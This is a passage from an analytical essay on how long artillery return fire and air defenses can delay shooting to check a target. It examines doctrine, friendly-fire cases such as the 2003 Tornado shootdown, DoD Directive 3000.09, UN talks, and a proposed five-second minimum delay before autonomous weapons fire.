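- An artillery target intelligence zone covers an area that the commander wants to watch, for example because it is out of range or the enemy's positions there are uncertain.

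A predicted impact in a critical friendly zone produces an immediate call for fire unless the radar operator overrides it. The call is a request, and the guns don't fire until it has passed through the remaining steps.

A censor zone works the other way, by making the radar ignore shots fired from inside it. Commanders can draw one around their own guns to keep the radar from reporting them as enemy artillery. But the radar will also ignore an enemy launcher that gets into the zone.

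The request then reaches AFATDS, the Army's fire-direction software. Operators can set it to forward missions automatically or hold them for review. The software also checks each target against protected zones, such as a no-fire area around a hospital. A no-fire area normally blocks a mission unless the headquarters that established it approves, although a commander under attack from inside the area may respond in self-defense. The check depends on accurate coordinates, and a 55-meter error can put a launcher on the wrong side of the boundary.

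The next step is clearance of fires, in which someone confirms that no friendly troops are near the target and no friendly aircraft are in the shells' path. Under centralized control, according to *ATP 3-09.12*, a brigade clears both the ground and the air before each mission. Under decentralized control, a radar works directly with one firing unit, which is faster but makes it critical to establish clearance procedures beforehand. The fastest route is a quickfire channel, which can send the radar's report straight to a battery's computer. Skipping intermediate headquarters saves time but leaves fewer people who can stop a bad mission. The manual still requires controls on such a channel to ensure clearance.

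The last chance to delay return fire is at the guns, because nobody can recall a shell once it is fired. In a "when ready" mission, the crew may fire as soon as they have loaded and aimed, while in an "at my command" mission they prepare, report ready, and wait for the order to fire.

### How much time is left for a check

Gonzalez describes return fire as a math problem that compares the time needed to find and hit the launcher with the time the enemy needs to leave. In the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2021), Spiess, D'Urbano and colleagues break the first of these into parts. Subtracting them from the time the launcher stays gives the longest affordable delay:

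time for a delay = time the launcher stays after firing − (acquisition + processing + air clearance + time at the guns + shells' flight)

How long a launcher stays in place after firing depends heavily on its type. A mortar crew that feels safe may stay for many minutes, while a modern self-propelled gun can leave soon after its last shot. AM General, a vehicle manufacturer, claimed in an advertisement in FA Journal (2020) that a truck-mounted howitzer could complete a fire mission in under three minutes. If that time includes setup, the howitzer would stay for even less than three minutes after its first shot, which is when the radar can first locate it.

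The times in this table are illustrative. Acquisition takes 10 seconds, preparing the guns takes 30, and the shells fly for 55, which is roughly the flight time over 15 kilometers. Processing takes 20 seconds through a headquarters and 5 through a quickfire channel. Clearing the airspace takes 60 seconds unless it has been cleared in advance.

| Route | Time to impact | Launcher stays 1 minute | Launcher stays 3 minutes | Launcher stays 10 minutes |
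|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, air not yet cleared | 175 s | Too late | 5 s left | 425 s left |
| Headquarters, air cleared in advance | 115 s | Too late | 65 s left | 485 s left |
| Quickfire channel, air cleared in advance | 100 s | Too late | 80 s left | 500 s left |

Against a launcher that leaves after three minutes, clearing the airspace in advance saves 60 seconds, and the quickfire channel saves only another 15. No option in the table is fast enough to hit a launcher that leaves after one minute, because acquisition, preparation and flight would take 95 seconds even if software cut processing and clearance to zero.

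Spiess and colleagues similarly concluded that, in real units, return fire directed by a division is mostly ineffective because of the distances and accumulated delays, even if clearance is fully digital and automated. Gonzalez is more optimistic about divisions but considers return fire by artillery unworkable in the deeper enemy territory a corps is responsible for. Radars may not reach that far, their location errors grow, and the shells take longer to arrive. Fires beyond a certain line on the map also require coordination with the air commander, which slows them if nobody has planned the use of the airspace.

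Faster automation would therefore help most where a headquarters is the bottleneck. The Army's Project Convergence aims to relieve that bottleneck by connecting any sensor to the best-placed weapon. Based on the numbers above, a better connection could save up to 20 seconds of processing, and automatic airspace clearance could save up to 60. A commander could use those 80 seconds either to check the target or to hit launchers that would otherwise escape.

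Airspace clearance can take far longer than a minute. The 1st Cavalry Division's artillery headquarters, where Spiess and colleagues developed their methods, practiced setting up free-fire areas, in which guns can fire without clearing each mission. The drill took more than an hour at first and eventually less than 30 minutes. Even the shorter time is much too long to wait after a launch, so the staff had to predict where the enemy's guns would be and clear those areas beforehand. The drawback is that a mistaken launch point inside a free-fire area goes through one fewer check before the guns fire.

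### Checking while the guns prepare

A check that runs alongside the other steps may delay return fire very little. But if the headquarters finishes a 60-second check of the target before passing on the mission, the shells land 60 seconds later. In the second row of the table, where the air is already clear, that would leave only 5 seconds against the three-minute launcher.

If instead the headquarters passes on the mission at once as "at my command", processing and preparation use 50 of those 60 seconds. The guns then wait only 10 seconds for the order to fire, which leaves 55 seconds. This arrangement also has the right default, because the guns don't fire if nobody finishes the check. However, it ties up a battery that might have another target.

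The check can include whether anything landed, evidence that comes too late for interception. Counterfire staff already collect reports of shelling, according to the Army manual. In the example of the rocket fired from 10 kilometers away, the predicted impact is 45 seconds after launch. Guns on the slowest route wouldn't be ready to fire until 120 seconds after launch, so people near the impact point would have more than a minute to report an explosion or its absence. On the quickfire route, the guns are ready about when the rocket lands.

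An active missile defense weakens that evidence, because if nothing lands, there may have been no launch or the defense may have intercepted the rocket. Ynetnews' *Iron Dome kicks into action after mistaking bullets for rockets* reports that in March 2018, local councils near Gaza at first said every rocket had been intercepted, although there had been no rockets.

Other checks can catch different mistakes. A call to friendly units can show that the shell was theirs, as in the Israeli cases of 2026. A drone can show whether a launcher is at the coordinates and whether civilians are next to it. More radar data may refine the location but can't show who lives there.

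### What a lost launcher costs

In the earlier formula for expected loss, a delay past the latest useful launch let a real missile through. The loss from delaying return fire comes later and is less certain. It depends on whether return fire would have destroyed the launcher, how many more times the launcher will fire, and how much harm those salvos will do.

Suppose that return fire destroys a launcher half the time if the launcher is still at the launch site, and that a surviving launcher will fire four more salvos, each causing 5 units of harm on average. Return fire that arrives before the launcher leaves then prevents 10 units of harm on average. If a one-minute check lowers the chance that the launcher is still there from 70 to 40 percent, the delay adds 3 units of expected harm from later salvos. If a strike on the wrong place does 100 units of harm and the check lowers the chance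 of one from 5 to 1 percent, the check prevents 4 units of expected harm, so it is worth making by a margin of 1 unit.

A missile defense reduces the harm from waiting. If interceptors stop 80 percent of the later projectiles, the harm from each salvo falls from 5 to 1, and the harm from delaying fire for the check falls from 3 to 0.6.

A delay also gives the launcher time to leave. Firing on its old position then wastes ammunition and endangers anyone still nearby, even if the mission was justified at first. A mission delayed too long should expire unless someone confirms that the launcher is still there.

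### When a delay lets more shells through

Delaying return fire is more like delaying interception when the launcher stays put and keeps firing. If a mortar fires every 10 seconds until return fire hits it, a 30-second check allows three more shells. Returning fire sooner can't save people from the first shell, but it may save them from later ones.

If a rocket launcher fires its whole load in 20 seconds, the same check may make no difference to the attack under way, because the last rocket leaves long before any return fire could arrive. The effect of the check then depends on whether the crew reloads on the spot or drives away.

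The difference almost disappears if a drone or another sensor finds a launcher that is about to fire. A strike can then prevent the next launch, but only if it lands in time. If the launcher will fire in two minutes, and the defending guns need 30 seconds to prepare and their shells take 55 seconds to arrive, a check can take at most 35 seconds. The Army uses the term "proactive counterfire" for attacks on enemy artillery before it can fire. A commander seldom knows when the next launch will happen, so it is tempting to treat every launcher as about to fire.

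### Following the launcher instead of racing it

Return fire can be delayed without losing the target if someone keeps watching it. The 1st Cavalry Division's artillery headquarters added an intelligence platoon to its command post to do this. After a radar located a launcher, analysts followed the vehicle with drone video or a radar that detects movement on the ground. When the vehicle stopped at a hiding place or its next firing position, they passed the new location to the officers choosing targets.

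Spiess and colleagues call this tactical patience. It gives the launcher's crew time to leave, but it also gives analysts minutes of observation instead of a single calculated point, and a vehicle that drives from a firing position to a hiding place is easier to recognize as a launcher. The method requires a sensor that can keep tracking the vehicle. If the vehicle disappears into a town or among other trucks, the defender has lost the target by waiting.

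In the headquarters' last three exercises, 75 percent of the enemy's firing systems were out of action within 36 hours, and the headquarters lost no more than 10 percent of its own artillery to enemy fire and targeting. These were command-post exercises, not combat, and the staff had changed several procedures at once. The officer who commanded the unit also co-wrote the article. Waiting looks promising, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from it.

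The same headquarters also used a method that involved much less checking. When the enemy's guns were quiet, it fired a few rockets at their most likely positions to provoke them into moving, transmitting or shooting back, and watched for the reaction. A wrong guess on an exercise map only wastes a few rockets, but near a town it could kill people at a place from which nobody had fired.

### The tank fire of March 25, 2018

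The Israeli army shelled two Hamas observation posts in northern Gaza on the night that Iron Dome fired at bullets from a Hamas exercise. Most accounts, including *Hamas machine-gun fire into Israel triggers Iron Dome interceptors* (Siryoti, 2018), say one tank did the shelling, while The Jerusalem Post says two did. Palestinian security sources reported no casualties, according to Ahram Online.

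The army quickly realized that it had not faced a rocket barrage. Zitun writes that it announced this shortly after the interceptors went up, and The Jordan Times' *Israel intercepts Hamas ‘machineguns’ after overnight air strikes* (2018) dates a similar statement to Sunday itself. In an early version of the announcement, quoted by Ynetnews, the army ruled out a barrage and said that nothing had fallen in Israel, but it was still checking whether anyone had fired a rocket or mortar at all.

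The time of the tank fire is less clear. Zitun dates only the reports of it, to about two hours after the incident. Ahram Online puts the shelling late on Sunday. The time of the sirens is also uncertain, since Julian (2018) gives about 10:30 p.m. and Gross gives shortly before midnight. The public reports of the shelling therefore seem to have followed the army's first correction, but the tank may have fired before or after it.

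Sources also disagree about the reason for the shelling. In Siryoti's article, the army says it was responding to machine-gun fire into Israel. OU's *Iron Dome Misfires After Code Red Missile Alert* (2018), a summary of a news agency report, instead says the army was retaliating for what it believed was a missile attack. The army's own explanation is better evidence of its official position, but it doesn't establish what the officers who ordered the shelling believed at the time.

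If the army struck because of gunfire, proof that there had been no rockets would not have canceled the strike. It would have been more useful to check whether Hamas had aimed the guns at Israel, and Gross suggests that the army may have been wrong about that. None of these accounts identifies the two posts as the source of the gunfire. An observation post can't drive away as a mobile launcher can, so the army could probably have waited for an answer without losing its targets.

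## Rules that would require a minimum delay

Neither the main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons nor any international treaty sets a minimum delay between a machine's selection of a target and the shot.

The U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ash Carter first signed in November 2012 and the department revised in January 2023. The revised version sets requirements for them but doesn't prohibit any particular one, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They must also follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

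The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot and Phalanx fit that definition in automatic mode. An operator who supervises such a weapon must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest the directive comes to a rule about time. It requires a window long enough for the operator to prevent that damage, but leaves designers and testers to work out how long the window should be.

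The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against time-critical attacks or attacks by many weapons at once, if they target equipment rather than people. The defenses that leave operators the least time can therefore be developed and fielded without this review, although the directive's other requirements still apply.

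### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Pentagon must then review it every year. One aim of the update is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (memorandum, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego).

The deadline fell on September 3. Almost two weeks later, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the department's policy, which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet published a replacement.

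### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, the countries failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute the outcome to both the United States and Russia. The CNA article adds that the agreement to continue talks left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

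Drafts from the 2025 sessions called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. They did not set a minimum delay in seconds. A limit on operating time is a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee an operator any time to stop a particular shot.

### The five-second proposal

In an April 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, explains the idea in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* with a hypothetical naval officer whose AI system gives a 94 percent confidence score that an attack boat is approaching. The officer has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal the system detected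 comes from that boat.

The five-second delay would be the default for lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. Military services and commanders could require a longer one. Commanders could also waive the delay when a mission required it, but under the report's version they would have to notify Congress.

The proposal excludes weapons that stop incoming munitions. ARI's examples are vehicle defenses such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which destroy rocket-propelled grenades and antitank missiles within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The land-based Phalanx is a system of the second type.

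Contrary to the report, a minimum delay alone can't make semi-autonomous operation the legal default. A weapon in automatic mode could wait five seconds, fire with nobody watching, and still comply. To change the default, the law would have to prohibit firing until a person consents.

A rule requiring a five-second delay would also have to specify whether each recommendation gets its own five seconds. If three appear together and their delays run at the same time, the operator has an average of 1.7 seconds for each, less than the three seconds ARI considers the least a person needs to build even minimal awareness of a situation.

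### Evidence from drivers

ARI bases its three-second figure on research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. It writes that understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, with diminishing returns after that, and places five seconds in the middle of the three-to-seven-second range.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested 34 people with animated clips of highway traffic, seen from the driver's seat and lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was moving slower than, faster than or at the same speed as their own. With longer clips, they judged the number of cars more accurately up to about 7 seconds and placed them more accurately up to about 12. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

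None of the clips lasted five seconds, so the study doesn't directly test ARI's five-second figure. It also doesn't show that people understand almost nothing in under three seconds. The paper's three-second minimum comes from a pilot in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough for them. In the main study, participants' sideways placement of the cars, which mostly reflects choosing the correct lane, did not improve significantly after three seconds.

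Lu and colleagues could not recommend one warning time for all situations, because the time a driver needs depends strongly on how complex the traffic is. They also found no significant link between whether participants felt a clip was long enough and how well they performed. Asking crews whether five seconds feels sufficient would therefore be a poor way to test the proposal.

Other driving research gives five seconds some support. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which few drivers got safely past a hazard with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better.

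But some tasks take longer. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter say that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds.

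People also differ widely in how long they take to resume control. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017), which says designers should allow for that whole range and not only the average.

These results probably give a rough lower limit on the time an air defense operator needs. An operator who looks up in response to a warning also has to work out what is where, and is likely to be more tired than the participants in the 2017 study, who were young and had no other task. Lu and colleagues warn that such differences may have led them to underestimate the time people need.

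The results don't apply well to the harder task of rejecting a false target. A driver who looks longer sees the actual cars, but a Patriot operator who looked longer at the Tornado's track would have kept seeing a missile symbol until the software changed it. In the illustrative timings given earlier, even checking the data already on the display and stopping the shot took 11 seconds. Five seconds may be enough to notice and understand a recommendation, but it is usually too short to find out that the recommendation is wrong.

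### Evidence from combat identification

ARI also gives an upper limit of about ten seconds, beyond which it says waiting can do real harm. It cites *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), but that study did not measure such a limit.

Twenty-four people played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game and tried to shoot only enemies. They could consult a handheld map of friendly soldiers' positions. In two of the four rounds, the map was ten seconds out of date, and participants shot at friendly soldiers significantly more often, even when they knew about the lag. They still shot at more than 90 percent of the enemies.

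The ten seconds in the experiment were the age of the information, not a required wait before firing, so the result doesn't show that taking ten seconds to decide is too long. Bryant and Smith call the ten-second figure "somewhat arbitrary", and they tested no other lag.

Their result does suggest that the display should update while the operator is deciding. If friendly positions update every ten seconds, a five-second window has a 50 percent chance of including an update. In another experiment, Bryant and Smith found that an up-to-date map or a rifle-mounted IFF device reduced shots at friendly soldiers without a required wait.

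### The Tornado had a minute, not ten seconds

ARI writes that the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the interceptor's impact. Its report gives the same figure for both of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003, citing Hawley's *Patriot Wars*.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The time from detection to impact should be longer than the time to decide, because it also includes the interceptor's flight. The two figures could both be right only if the crew fired almost at once and left most of the minute unused. Even then, the crew had far more than ten seconds to decide.

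This correction weakens the argument for a five-second minimum. The crew that shot down the friendly Tornado had about 12 times that long, although ARI presents the loss as an example of an operator with too little time to do more than watch. ARI acknowledges that the incident doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircraft. With the correct figure, the incident is evidence that a much longer window can fail too.

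### The exclusion depends on the label

ARI justifies the exclusion for inbound munitions on the grounds that physics sets the time available and the target is "a projectile already in flight". But the weapon identifies a target as a projectile only by the label on its track, and in several of the best-known mistakes that label was wrong.

| Case | What the system or crew took the target for | Would the five-second minimum apply? |
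|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | Ballistic missile | No |
| Iron Dome, March 2018 | Rocket or mortar fire | No |
| *Gettysburg*, December 2024 | "Unknown" (system), anti-ship missiles (crew) | Unclear |

In the *Gettysburg* case, whether the exclusion applies depends on whose identification of the targets counts. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the minimum might not either, because it applies only after a machine's recommendation, and the captain decided to fire on targets that the system had not identified as missiles. In the Iron Dome case, the commander described having five seconds to decide, so the minimum would have given him no extra time even without the exclusion.

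The exclusion could also apply to whole weapon systems instead of individual targets. The report from Americans for Responsible Innovation refers to "time-critical defensive systems", which might exempt Patriot. In that case, the minimum delay would not protect even a friendly aircraft that Patriot correctly identified as an aircraft but mistook for a hostile one.

The exclusion also exempts many shots that could be delayed by five seconds. By the earlier calculations, a sea-skimming missile at 300 meters per second leaves 62 seconds to spare, a rocket fired from 10 kilometers leaves 26, and a mortar shell fired from 4 kilometers leaves 8. Five seconds is too long only for the fastest missiles, missiles the radar detects late, and mass attacks in which the launcher has no spare time.

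### Better ways to write the exclusion

Congress could base the exemption on the time available instead of the type of target. The weapon would have to wait five seconds or until the last moment when a launch could still be useful, whichever came first. Against a sea-skimming missile traveling at 300 meters per second, the weapon would wait the full five seconds. If a faster missile left only four seconds, the weapon would wait no more than four. Against a missile traveling at 2,000 meters per second, it would fire at once. Because the wait would always end in time for a useful launch, the defense would lose at most the chance for a second shot.

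This version would have covered the Tornado, but it would have required a delay of only five seconds out of the available minute. A rule that made the crew wait for most of the minute would have given the system a better chance to correct the label. Such a rule would be dangerous in a mass attack, when launchers can't hold fire, so Congress could limit it to cases in which the system detects only one or two threats.

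The software would also have to calculate the latest useful launch time from the speed the radar measures, not the typical speed for the target's labeled type. Otherwise, mislabeling an aircraft as something faster could shorten the wait before firing. Measured speed would not help with a false track that appears to move like a missile, but the crew would still have up to five seconds to question it.

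A rule could also vary the delay with the system's confidence in the label. Suppose a defense labels 100 tracks as missiles, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. The software is at least 95 percent confident about 80 of the missiles and 4 of the aircraft. Its confidence is justified on average, because only 4 of those 84 labels are wrong. But a rule that waives the delay at 95 percent confidence or higher would still waive it for 4 of the 10 friendly aircraft.

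The result would be worse if the software were overconfident. The ARI report warns that machine-learning systems can give wrong answers with high confidence in conditions that differ from their training data. Patriot's fixed rules had a similar weakness in the Tornado case. A high score from the software that chose the label should not be enough to cancel the delay. Nor should agreement from another Patriot radar be enough, as the F/A-18 loss showed. Agreement from a different kind of sensor would be a better reason.

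A third approach would require the delay for any track on a published return route, whatever its classification. This rule would have covered the Tornado. An enemy who learned the route could send a missile along it, but the defense could still intercept the missile if the delay ended at the last moment when launching an interceptor would be useful.

Commanders can also reduce the danger without delaying any shots. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which areas their missiles could reach.

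### The objection about lost tempo

The main military objection is that an opponent without a required delay will fire first. ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. If the delay were written into public law, an attacker would also know how long the defense has to wait.

The delay matters more at short range. Suppose two armored vehicles meet, each needs 4 seconds to detect the other and aim, and a shell takes 2 seconds to arrive. The crew without a delay hits its target after 6 seconds. The crew with a 5-second delay can't fire until 9 seconds have passed, so it may be dead before it fires. If they fire from far enough away that their missiles take a minute to arrive, both crews launch long before either missile hits, so the delay matters much less.

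ARI replies that U.S. weapons already operate with delays from slow data links and limited computing power. This is a weak answer, because adding five seconds to an existing delay still makes it longer. The reply works only if the required wait overlaps with another step, as it could in return fire. The exclusion for inbound munitions would not apply there, since the target is a launcher and its crew. In the earlier example, the guns needed 30 seconds to prepare, so a five-second wait during that time would not delay firing. It also wouldn't achieve much, because a useful check of a launch site takes about a minute.

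ARI also points out that Aegis and Patriot leave a few seconds for supervision despite their speed. Some delay is therefore compatible with air defense, but a five-second minimum would still slow a weapon whose window is only two or three seconds.

The waiver is the proposal's strongest answer to the objection that a delay would slow combat too much. A commander who expects close fights could waive the delay for them and keep it for slower strikes on buildings, ships or vehicles. But commanders might waive it for a whole campaign, which would remove the protection in wartime, when the largest number of friendly aircraft are flying near air defenses. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting each waiver to a few days and one kind of target.

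A minimum delay is least useful when a weapon has lost contact with its operator, because nobody can see the weapon's recommendation and a five-second wait only slows it down. The Americans for Responsible Innovation report calls loss of contact the strongest military case for autonomy, since a drone that needs approval may be useless if the enemy jams its radio link. The law would have to either require consent, which would stop the drone from firing, or accept that nobody will review the shot.

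### Washington in 2026

Official U.S. policy has favored speed. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed". The Pentagon also adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. After the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against it.

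Some members of Congress have resisted parts of the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new directive sped up fielding, shortened testing, or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also concerned about the short deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions of autonomy instead of replacing them. Those definitions could also determine which weapons a minimum delay would cover.

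Arms Control Today also reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. The rules bind the Pentagon only if the full Congress passes them and they become law.

Witnesses discussed decision time at a September 16 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Oliverio reports. She said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

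Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that lawmakers should consider how a weapon fails in a particular environment and whether investigators can audit its decisions afterward, as well as how autonomous it is. Congress could also learn from such audits whether operators had used a five-second delay to reject false targets.
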